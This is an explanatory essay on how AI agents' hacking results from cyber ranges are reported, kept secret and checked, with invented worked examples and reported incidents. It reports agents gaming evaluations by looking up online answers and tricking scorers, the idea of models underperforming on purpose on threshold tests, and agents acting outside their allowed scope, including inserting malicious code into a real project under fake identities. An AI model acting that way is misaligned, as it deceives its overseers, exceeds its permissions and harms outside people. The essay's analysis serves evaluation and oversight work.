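# Secrecy and the checking of AI hacking results from cyber ranges

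## What a range test reports and what can be kept secret

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people carry out attacks for training or testing. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) traces the first ranges to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. Armed forces use ranges because the real network is often unsuitable for experiments. *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015) lists the usual obstacles: testers cannot reliably get into the real network, the equipment is too important to risk, or the system is too complex for a controlled experiment.

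More recently, governments and companies have begun to test AI agents on ranges. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can act over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It began with chat questions and moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver extracts a hidden string from a target system. These puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI now also uses ranges for this reason, as it explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

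A range result is a published claim about how far an agent got in attacking a range, together with the conditions of the test. Testers often publish the claim and hold back the network, the route through it or the logs. How much an outsider can check depends on which parts are withheld and by whom.

### How a test runs

Tarn Freight, a haulage firm invented for this example, has four machines: a public web server, a clerk's workstation, a file server and a payroll database. The agent starts on a fifth machine, the attacker's, with no passwords and a connection only to the web server. Its goal is to read a random string that the tester has planted in the payroll database. The scenario consists of the network, the starting point, the goal and the rules.

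The tester has also planted a route of six steps:

1. Identify an outdated program on the web server.
2. Break in through it.
3. Recover the clerk's password from a settings file.
4. Log in to the clerk's workstation.
5. Find the database password on the file server.
6. Read the string.

The agent knows none of this. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), as in most such tests, it gets an entry point and objectives but no attack script. It writes a command, software runs it on the attacking machine and returns the output, and the agent reads that and writes the next command. The tools can be ordinary. For the puzzle test in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), the agents had a command line, the Python programming language and Kali Linux, an operating system that includes security tools.

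A token budget limits how long this can go on by capping the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model may read and write in one run. Tarn Freight's tester allows 5 million tokens, while AISI allowed 100 million on its ranges in the spring of 2026.

A single run is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the model's output varies from run to run and an early guess can determine the rest of the run. The tester therefore restores the network to its original state and repeats the test, perhaps ten times. The instructions for a two-machine range in Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations* recommend using each pair of machines only once, so that no run starts with changes left by an earlier one.

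Suppose three of the ten runs at Tarn Freight reach the string, and the other seven stop after 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 steps. The tester can report that the agent completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, or that it completed 4 of 6 steps on average. Both figures are correct, but they leave different impressions. AISI reported both kinds of figure when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attacked The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps.

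Completion is easier to verify than the number of steps, because the string exists in one place and the agent either has it or does not. Counting steps records more of what happened, but it requires a list of expected steps, which agents do not always follow. An agent that found an unplanned hole leading from the web server straight into the database would finish with half the steps unticked. Testers have ways to handle this. The security company Irregular structures the scenarios in its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* with attack trees, diagrams that record what each operation depends on. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how the same company plants markers, such as oddly named apps, for a later benchmark on real systems. If the name of a hidden app appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past a barrier, even if it never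 finishes the job.

### The seven layers of a range result

Everything that a tester knows about such a test falls into seven layers. For Tarn Freight they look like this:

1. **Claim and score:** the agent reached the payroll database in 3 of 10 runs.
2. **Model version and safeguard settings:** the exact version, and whether the developer's barriers against hacking requests were on.
3. **Budget and tools:** 5 million tokens per run, a Kali Linux machine, no internet.
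4. **Scoring rule and human baseline:** what counts as success or as a step, and an estimate that a professional would need three hours.
5. **Transcripts:** the full log of what the agent read, wrote and did in each run.
6. **Network description:** the four machines, their software, accounts, connections and defences.
7. **Working solution path:** the six steps, with the commands that carry them out.

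Much of the upper half of the list resembles the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). That checklist covers what a developer should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including the exact model version, the active safeguards, the scoring method, the number of runs and the human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to extend to cybersecurity without much trouble.

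A claim made without supporting evidence can be hard even to state correctly. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). An unnamed official later gave a weaker account, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. These tests were on government systems rather than a range, but the same difficulty applies, because outsiders can't tell which account is right without a scoring rule or a transcript.

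A model's name is not enough to identify what was tested. AISI's April count for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones was 3 in 10; in May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gave 6 in 10 under the same name. A new version, different settings or, with so few runs, luck could explain the gap. Whether safeguards were on matters at least as much. Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, with their cyber safeguards off, and AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect the models as released to the public.

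Tools can matter more than the choice of model. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks with two different sets of software around it. The model succeeded on 3 networks when it had to write low-level commands itself, and on 37 when it planned in broad tasks and specialised programs carried them out. Capturing just one critical asset counted as success, so someone who saw only "37 of 40" might well imagine that 37 networks were fully captured.

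Transcripts can reveal errors that scores cannot. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which agents found the answers to hacking puzzles on blogs, and others in which graders counted refusals as failures. They also read the logs of a customer-service test and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing these raised the average score across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. At Tarn Freight, the transcripts might show that a server crash caused one of the seven failures. If the internet had been on, they might also have shown that one of the three successes came from a lucky search result.

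Readers need a description of the network to judge what a result shows. "Hardened enterprise network" is a fair summary of Zero Energy, but a reader given only that phrase would overrate the result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports two of AISI's own caveats, that no security team was watching the network and that a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside.

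In practice, disclosing one of the lower layers can reveal another. Meta's description of its range includes the accounts, the shared folders and an administrator's guessable password, and a competent reader could write the solution from it. AISI, by contrast, planted no route in Zero Energy. The first working path came from the agents' own runs, so anyone with the transcripts of the successful runs also has the path.

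### Who keeps a layer secret, and who can release it

There are three sources of secrecy, and they differ mainly in whose consent it takes to end them.

Legal classification is the strictest form of secrecy, and disclosing classified information to a person without clearance is an offence. The agency that classified the information, or a higher authority in the same government, can declassify it, but the laboratory that ran the test and the company that supplied the model cannot. The benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created in the United States in June 2026 is classified. Other information about government testing may be withheld for other reasons. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part in the voluntary US testing programme, but that alone does not mean the list is classified.

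Restricted handling covers material that classification law does not protect but that government rules or a contract keep from circulating. The party that imposed the restriction can lift it. For example, Hwang and Bush worked under an Air Force contract, and an Air Force public affairs office reviewed their report before clearing it for the general public, including foreign nationals. When contracts impose the restrictions, several parties may have to consent. If an outside firm built the Tarn Freight network under a confidentiality clause and a developer lent an unreleased model on its own terms, the tester needs the firm's consent to publish the network and the developer's consent to publish the exact model version.

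The remaining secrecy is the tester's own choice, and only the tester can reverse it. Kirgis and colleagues expect benchmark creators and developers to cite trade secrets, privacy and contamination as reasons for it. Contamination means that a model has seen a test's solution, in training or during the run, so its score overstates its skill. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, released their networks and code.

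Government involvement does not by itself make a range's details secret. Cashman and colleagues, of the US Air Force and MIT, openly describe a National Guard exercise on a Defense Department range, including its roughly 1,500 virtual machines, the mix of Windows and Linux servers, and the vulnerabilities left in place for the attackers. A single test can also involve all three sources of secrecy. If the tester had copied Tarn Freight from a ministry's real network, closely enough for its weaknesses to reveal something about the original, it would be a network replica, and the ministry might classify the description. A contract could also keep the model version secret, while the tester withheld the transcripts purely by preference. An outsider who wanted the transcripts would then need to ask the tester rather than the ministry.

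### Rerun, replication and audit

Outsiders can check a range result in three ways. A rerun repeats the test on the same scenario with the same model and settings. A replication tests the same claim on a different range, built or run by someone else. In an audit, someone who did not run the test inspects the original scenario, scoring and transcripts. Many authors use "replicate" more loosely, for any attempt to get the same result again.

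| Layer | Rerun | Replication | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and score | Yes, for comparison | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and safeguard settings | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Budget and tools | Exact | Exact or equivalent | Exact |
| Scoring rule and human baseline | Exact rule; baseline optional | Equivalent rule; baseline helps to match difficulty | Both |
| Transcripts | No | No | Yes |
| Network description | A working copy | An outline: size, defences, starting access | In full |
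| Working solution path | Only if the score counts steps | No | Yes |

To rerun the Tarn Freight test, a second laboratory needs copies of the four machines or a written description complete enough to rebuild them. It does not need the solution if success means reading the string. To reproduce the average of 4 steps in 6 as well, it needs the list of steps, which is most of the solution. The choice of scoring rule affects how much a tester has to disclose later.

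Suppose the payroll database accepts a blank password by mistake, and all three successful runs got in that way. A rerun would repeat the mistake and produce much the same score. An auditor who read the transcripts would probably notice it within an hour, but would learn nothing new about how often the agent succeeds, because an audit adds no runs. A replication on another small firm's network would avoid that mistake, but if the agent failed all ten runs there, the second laboratory could not be sure whether the original claim was wrong or its own network was harder. It would need the outline of Tarn Freight, and preferably the three-hour human estimate, to judge whether the two networks are comparable.

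### Access to the model is a separate obstacle

Publishing all seven layers would still not let everyone rerun the test. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not allow others to reproduce every result, since the model version may be private. Because the range belongs to the tester and the model to its developer, an outsider would need permission from both.

Singer and colleagues had the networks, code and solutions for their own benchmark, but could not evaluate OpenAI's "o" or GPT-5 models because a safeguard in the public interface stopped those models from executing attacks. Outsiders trying to rerun Zero Energy would face the same barrier even with a perfect copy of the range, because AISI tested the models with safeguards off. Access can also end suddenly. The Associated Press reported that in June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to keep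 foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that the company disabled both for all customers to comply.

It is also common for a researcher to have full use of a model but no access to the tester's range. The researcher cannot rerun the test but can attempt a replication, given the claim, the settings and an outline of the network. An auditor does not need the model, because the transcripts record the completed runs.

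## Deciding what to withhold, and for how long

A reason for secrecy may justify withholding one layer of a range result but not another. Before relying on a reason, a tester should be able to explain how disclosure would cause harm, which layers contain the harmful detail, who would misuse it and when the danger will end. The end date matters as much as the rest, because without one, a secret that made sense for six months can last for decades.

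### Flaws, real networks and attack methods

The simplest reason to withhold material is that it reveals an unpatched flaw. Suppose the web server at Tarn Freight, the invented haulage firm, ran a current program with a flaw that its maker had not yet fixed. Anyone who learned of the flaw could use it against every other organisation running the same program. The flaw would appear in the network description, the solution path and the transcripts, so the tester should withhold those passages from the public but share them with the maker, which needs the details to write a patch. This reason for secrecy ends once the patch is out and users have had time to install it. It doesn't apply to the outdated program in the original example, whose flaw is already public. But agents sometimes find flaws that nobody planted, so a tester has to read the successful transcripts before concluding that a range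 contains nothing dangerous.

A replica of a real network creates a danger that lasts longer. A description of the replica gives an attacker the original's layout, account names and weak points, and lets them rehearse the attack in private. The harmful details are again in the network description, the solution path and the transcripts, where any line of output may contain a real machine's name. Even the score is sensitive if it appears with the owner's name, since "an agent reached the turbine controls in 4 of 10 runs" would then identify a plant worth attacking. The owner should see everything, because only the owner can repair the real network. The need for secrecy lasts until the owner has repaired or replaced whatever the replica copied, even if the range is retired sooner. For a weapon system, that may take decades. A network that the tester invented gives no such reason for secrecy,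 however realistic it is.

Some ranges also reveal what a government can detect or exploit. If a range includes an agency's own alarms, the transcripts record which actions set them off and which did not. If the planned route uses a flaw that only the agency knows about, the solution path reveals it. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created, but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. This is a reason to withhold details of the alarms, the agency's own techniques and any score that depends on them, but not the number of runs, the token budget or the safeguard settings.

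The tester has to keep details of an agency's methods from the general public, since foreign intelligence services would read them too. Hickok points out that this also excludes many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure, and possibly the model's own developers if they lack clearance. The reason for secrecy ends when the agency replaces the method or the method becomes widely known. Outsiders can't see when that happens, so the agency should set a review date at the start.

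A solution path can help attackers even when the network is invented and every flaw in it is public, because it gives them instructions and not just a claim that the attack worked. How much it helps depends on whether the steps work on other networks. The route through Tarn Freight consists of a known flaw and some badly stored passwords, and its exact commands work only on those four machines, so publishing it would teach attackers very little. If an agent found a new way past a common defence, the tester could reasonably give it to defenders at once and withhold it from the public until the defenders had a countermeasure.

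Disclosing tools is usually harmless. The exception is specialised attack software like that of Singer and colleagues, which can be more useful to an attacker than any single attack path.

### Keeping answers from models but not from auditors

Contamination inflates the score. To prevent it, the tester has to keep the solution path, the planted string and the successful transcripts off the open internet. Publishing a full network description is less risky, though a model that had seen it could skip much of the exploring. Once the tester retires the scenario, contamination is no longer a reason to withhold any of this material.

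There is good evidence that agents look up answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described a search of the centre's old transcripts for cheating. They count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it, whatever the model's intentions, because the score is misleading either way.

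*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI used AI models to review the transcripts, since reading them all by hand would have taken too long. CAISI designed the early versions of these reviewers to flag too much, including every internet search. Staff then checked the flagged passages by hand and refined the criteria, adding examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Several models then judged the transcripts independently, and CAISI combined their verdicts. People confirmed each successful case of cheating that CAISI reported.

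One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past capture-the-flag competitions. Competitors or organisers had posted solutions to many of them online, and the agents had internet access. CAISI found four cases in which an agent solved a puzzle with an answer from the internet, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its older model o3. In one GPT-5 run, the agent downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that mark that competition's hidden strings, and submitted the match.

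The same search found two more cases involving o3 on a different test, SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software. Programmers had already fixed these bugs, and o3 fetched the newer code and read the fix. CAISI found no other model that succeeded in this way.

Hamin and Edelman found that models obtained a solution by such lookups in 0.3% of Cybench transcripts, which they call a lower bound because the reviewers may have missed cases. Pooling the models also hides differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, each model attempted 498 tasks once, so o3's two lookups amount to 0.4% of its runs, compared with 0.1% for all models together. The number of attempts at each Cybench puzzle varied by model, but GPT-5's share was probably above 0.3%, since it accounts for three of the four cases.

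These figures show that agents sometimes look up published answers when they can. They give no sign that lookups raised Cybench scores much overall, and they don't measure how many answers the models had absorbed in training. The figures are also for 2025 models. CAISI's *Background* cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more often, so a similar test with open internet access might find more lookups today. Lookups can also have a larger effect on other benchmarks. According to the same page, the testing company Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks it was using.

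A tester can stop agents from looking up solutions online by restricting their internet access, without keeping anything secret. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit only approved sites. These restrictions don't keep published solutions out of training data, so there is still a case for keeping solutions unpublished. Even unpublished solutions can leak inside the test. CAISI's agents once found a Cybench answer in a configuration file they could open. Private tasks can also have faulty scoring. On CAISI's partly private version of another hacking benchmark, agents tricked the scoring software in at least 4.8% of transcripts.

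None of this justifies hiding solutions from auditors. An auditor can read a solution without contaminating the test, as long as the solution stays off the internet and out of training data. Auditors also need solutions to do their work. CAISI's reviewers, which were AI models, often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, particularly on capture-the-flag puzzles, where designers hide the flags in many different ways. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Testers can therefore show answers to some models, but they have to keep them away from the agent under test and out of the data that will train later agents.

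CAISI suggests that benchmark makers consider sharing solutions only on request, or protecting them against automated copying. A tester can also publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private for future tests. Open transcripts have already helped people check results on the SWE-bench leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could read later fixes in a project's version history, others went through the agents' logs, which SWE-bench hosts, to see how far this had affected the rankings.

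### Secret thresholds and contractors' property

Testers may also worry that developers will tune their models to a known threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, a model that passes a classified threshold of cyber capability becomes a "covered frontier model". Suppose developers knew the threshold was 3 completed runs out of 10 on a particular set of ranges. A company that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to do badly on those ranges while leaving it just as capable elsewhere. To prevent this, the tester has to hide the scenarios, solutions and transcripts from developers until it replaces the scenarios.

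The case for hiding the threshold itself is weaker. A developer who knows the threshold but not the ranges can't easily aim for a score just below it without making the model worse at hacking in general or having it underperform whenever it recognises a test. Hiding the threshold also may not work for long, because a developer could submit several versions of a model and see which receive the label. Hickok objects to such secrecy because smaller companies, researchers and journalists have no way to know how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. If the tester does keep the threshold secret, the reason for secrecy ends when a new threshold replaces it.

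A contractor that builds ranges loses business if rivals can copy them, so it may insist on withholding the network description, the solution path and its own software. This is a reason to withhold them from the public, since competitors could read anything published, but an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement poses little risk. The score, the number of runs and the scoring rule are rarely worth copying, and a contract that keeps them secret protects the firm's reputation more than its product. The commercial reason for secrecy no longer applies once the contractual restriction ends or the firm agrees to publication. A government can avoid most of the problem by buying the right to publish when it orders the range.

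### The case for withholding more

Judging each layer separately is risky because details that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, and the tester does not know what an attacker already has. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Suppose a report on a replica leaves out the owner's name but includes the make of the control equipment and the number of substations. If a job advertisement lists the same equipment and a public filing gives the same number of substations, an attacker can identify the owner and learn from the report that an agent can get through the owner's defences.

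The Pentagon used this argument when its weapons-testing office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website on 30 July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of weaknesses in US defences and infrastructure. This is plausible because AI makes it easier to collect and compare thousands of documents, so the mosaic theory is probably a stronger argument now than when analysts did this by hand. Testers can also release withheld material later, but they can't easily undo publication. Withholding everything therefore looks like the cautious choice to an official who cannot foresee every combination.

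The main objection is that the argument has no natural limit, because nobody can prove a detail harmless if some unknown second detail might combine with it to reveal something harmful. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, examined how US agencies had used the argument to refuse requests for records. In the abstract, which Free Government Information reproduces, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but finds that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable and overbroad ways. A tester can answer the objection by naming the harmful conclusion and the facts that lead to it, as in the substation example. Token budgets, run counts and safeguard settings would rarely be among those facts, because they describe the test and not anybody's network.

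Withholding everything also does harm. The Pentagon reports described shortcomings in weapons, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that hiding malfunctions could get service members killed. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to post its annual reports online. It also quotes Gabe Murphy, an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, who said that Congress would have much less information for deciding how to buy weapons.

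The withdrawal probably came too late to keep the reports from a determined adversary, who had years to copy them. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, has since put its own archive of them online (POGO, 2026). Withdrawing a report years after its release mostly inconveniences people who had no reason to keep a copy. Because publication is so hard to undo, a tester should look for harmful combinations before releasing a report.

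### What US classification rules allow

US rules already limit the reasons for classifying information and how long it can stay classified. These limits are in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526. The order still appears to be in force. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) states that the order requires the report. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* linked to the order when explaining that executive orders govern almost the whole classification system.

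An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or produced or commissioned it, so a range that a contractor builds for an agency can qualify. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods, and infrastructure vulnerabilities that relate to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, the official must not classify it, though the order gives nobody a right to enforce this in court.

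A replica of a power grid could meet these conditions, and so could an agency's own attack technique. Secrecy to prevent contamination would be harder to justify, because the official would have to explain how a spoiled test damages national security. The official might be able to do that for the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which officials rely on to recognise dangerous models, but probably not for a routine test on an invented network.

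The order forbids indefinite classification, so the official has to name a date or an event that will end it. If no earlier date is possible, the limit is normally 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The exceptions protect human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, which a cyber range is unlikely to contain. For a cyber range, the official can write "when the maker has released a patch" or "when the laboratory retires the scenario" in the declassification instructions. This is much better for outsiders than the 10-year default, because details of a 2026 test released in 2036 will be of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

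Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If half the runs on a secret range failed because a server crashed, the agency cannot classify the logs to hide the crash. It could still classify them because they describe a real substation, which would also hide the crash. Under the ban on restraining competition, an agency should not classify information to shield a contractor from its rivals.

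Other provisions favour deciding layer by layer what to withhold. An agency must mark which portions of a document are classified. If only a small portion is classified, the agency should move it to a separate addendum whenever practicable and leave the rest unclassified. The White House order accepts the mosaic theory only in a limited form. An official may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal an additional association that the individual facts do not, and if that association itself meets the conditions for classification.

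People with authorised access to information can challenge its classification if they believe it is improper. Agencies must offer them an impartial review, protect them from retaliation and tell them of their right to appeal to an interagency panel. A cleared scientist at a testing laboratory could use this procedure to object to a secret scoring rule, but an outsider could not.

Agencies often classify too much. A Pentagon memo of 5 October 2026, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, attributes "incorrect classifications" to outdated procedures. The time limits can also be very long. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board complains that records of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 are still secret as their 25-year deadline approaches.

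Most classification decisions apply earlier ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute counts 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. In a derivative decision, staff carry an existing classification over to a new document. Whoever writes the classification guide for a range therefore decides what most later reports on it can contain, and should treat the seven layers separately.

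These limits do not apply to material that is restricted but not classified. The US government's main label for such material is "controlled unclassified information", which covers information that agencies must or may safeguard under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that the label rests on a different executive order. Defence officials used it in 2026 to block publication of an annual audit of the F-35 fighter, The Straits Times reports. The Pentagon has also asked Congress for broad authority to withhold such records from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). The classification order does not require a reason or an end date for restricting unclassified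 material, so a tester who restricts a range result this way should record both anyway.

### A worked decision for a power company

Ostrey Power is an invented regional electricity company. In October 2026, a US government laboratory copies its office network and the control system of one substation. The AI agent starts on an office workstation and has to open a circuit breaker at the substation. It succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, both times through a flaw in the controller software that its maker did not know about. An outside firm built the simulated controllers and owns their code.

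The laboratory now lists its reasons for secrecy and estimates when each will lapse:

- **Unpatched flaw:** June 2027, when the maker has released a patch and customers have installed it.
- **Contamination:** December 2028, when the laboratory plans to retire the range.
- **Contractor's property:** December 2029, when the confidentiality clause ends.
- **Real network:** 2031, when Ostrey plans to replace both of the networks that the laboratory copied.

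A detail stays secret until the last reason that applies to it has lapsed.

| Layer | Publish now | Withhold, and why | Who may see it meanwhile | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and score | 2 of 10 runs on a replica of a power company | Ostrey's name: real network | Ostrey, auditors | 2031 |
| Model version and safeguard settings | Everything | Nothing | Everyone | Now |
| Budget and tools | Everything | Nothing | Everyone | Now |
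| Scoring rule and human baseline | Success means opening the breaker; hours a professional would need | List of expected steps: real network, contamination | Ostrey, auditors | 2031 |
| Transcripts | How many there are and how the laboratory checked them | Full text: flaw, real network, contamination | Ostrey, auditors; the controller's maker sees the passages on the flaw | Notice of the flaw in June 2027, full text in 2031 |
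| Network description | Rough size, types of defence, starting access | Layout, names and software versions: real network, contamination. Controller code: property, contamination | Ostrey, auditors | Code in December 2029, the rest in 2031 |
| Working solution path | Nothing | All steps: flaw, real network, contamination | Ostrey, auditors; the controller's maker sees the step that uses the flaw | 2031 |

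Before publishing the second column, the laboratory should check whether its contents, combined with other public information, identify Ostrey. If the contractor has announced Ostrey as a customer, "a replica of a power company" may be enough to identify it. The laboratory could then write "an infrastructure operator" and describe the goal as "disrupting a physical process". Readers would lose some detail but still have the score and the test conditions.

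If an official decides to classify the layout, the instruction could set declassification for when the copied networks are replaced, or October 2036 at the latest. If the laboratory had invented the network, it could have published everything except the controller code in December 2028. Copying a real company adds more than two years of secrecy, so the laboratory should first ask whether the test needs a replica.

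## What a tester can publish from a restricted range

AISI's ranges appear to be restricted rather than classified, so the institute can decide much of what the public learns about them. Its routine posts give scores and a few test conditions. AISI published much more after an incident in July 2026, when agents under test tried to deceive real people on the open internet. Its report on that incident is the best evidence of what it could publish routinely.

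### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In its April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to get from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes the attack in more detail. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software (work out how a program functions without its source code). The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones.

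The attack ends with control of the network in one of these accounts and with the theft of data from a database in the other. Both can be right if the database is the last system compromised, but a reader can't tell from them exactly what Mythos Preview did when it "completed" the range.

Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. The April post doesn't say how many steps it has or how long it would take a human. Mythos Preview didn't finish the range, but AISI warned against reading much into this because the model got stuck on the ordinary office IT sections. A Mythos model has since finished it, according to *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, Tech Jacks Solutions' brief on AISI's 13 May update.

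Neither range resembles a well-defended company. In July AISI described its ranges as chains of vulnerabilities that begin once the attacker has access to the network. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI writes in the April post that "we built" The Last Ones, but it had outside help. On its page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the security company SpecterOps displays a note of thanks in which AISI credits it with expertise in "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026). The note does not specify which range SpecterOps worked on or who owns the designs.

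A contract with the range's builder, SpecterOps, may limit what AISI can publish. SpecterOps also sells ranges to other clients, and it advertises scenarios based on attacks that its staff have carried out in real clients' networks. If The Last Ones is one of these, publishing its solution path would teach attackers a method that has worked on real companies, so AISI would have a stronger reason to withhold it than it usually would for an invented network.

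### The routine posts

The paper by Folkerts and colleagues is AISI's main description of its method. According to AISI's list of posts, AISI tested seven models on two custom-built ranges for the paper. On The Last Ones, the agent used a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and it had Kali Linux and some additional hacking tools. AISI's later posts are short and refer readers to the paper for details of the range.

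The table compares the April post on Mythos Preview with the post that AISI published in August about the incident.

| Layer | Mythos Preview post, April 2026 | Incident post, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and score | Yes for The Last Ones; for Cooling Tower, only that the model failed | Yes for actions outside the rules; no range scores |
| Model version and safeguard settings | In part: the model's name, no safeguard settings | In part: names of two of the seven models, safeguards off |
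| Budget and tools | In part: 100 million tokens, no list of tools, nothing on internet access | In part: internet on, no token budget |
| Scoring rule and human baseline | In part: 32 steps and 20 hours, no rule for counting a step | In part: what AISI counted as out of scope, no human baseline |
| Transcripts | No | In part: a narrative of four behaviours |
| Network description | In part: a corporate network without defenders | No, except that one range was new |
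| Working solution path | No, apart from milestones marked on a chart | No |

AISI gives no reason in the April post for holding anything back. The risk of contamination would justify withholding the solution path and the transcripts, and the builder's property rights might justify withholding the network description, but neither explains why the post omits the safeguard settings.

The post on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reports results from the same two ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and failed on Cooling Tower. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* repeats the warning that the network had no active defences. Reusing a range lets readers compare models even if they can't inspect the network. The comparison is only fair if the range and the settings stayed the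 same, so AISI should give each range a version number and record any changes.

AISI disclosed more about settings in its later post on Zero Energy, its hardened range, which stated that GPT-6 Astra ran with its cyber safeguards off. On 28 September it also published a different kind of result, reporting that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by corrupting software that the target relies on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that AISI simulated the volunteers who maintain such software.

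To judge the September result, a reader needs the agent's instructions more than a map of the network, because whether an attack is unauthorised depends on what the tester allowed. Ignoring an explicit ban is different from acting without any instruction on the matter, and a percentage doesn't show which the agent did.

### What AISI disclosed after the July incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing an existing range with a new one, in 122 runs across seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to vouch for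 the code. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI disclosed several facts of a kind that its April post lacks:

- **Settings:** the internet was on and the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking requests, were off. AISI explains that it does this "to best assess the maximum capability of models".
- **Runs by model:** Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35.
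- **Its own mistakes:** in a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope.
- **Weak monitoring:** AISI had no system watching the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the problem afterwards.

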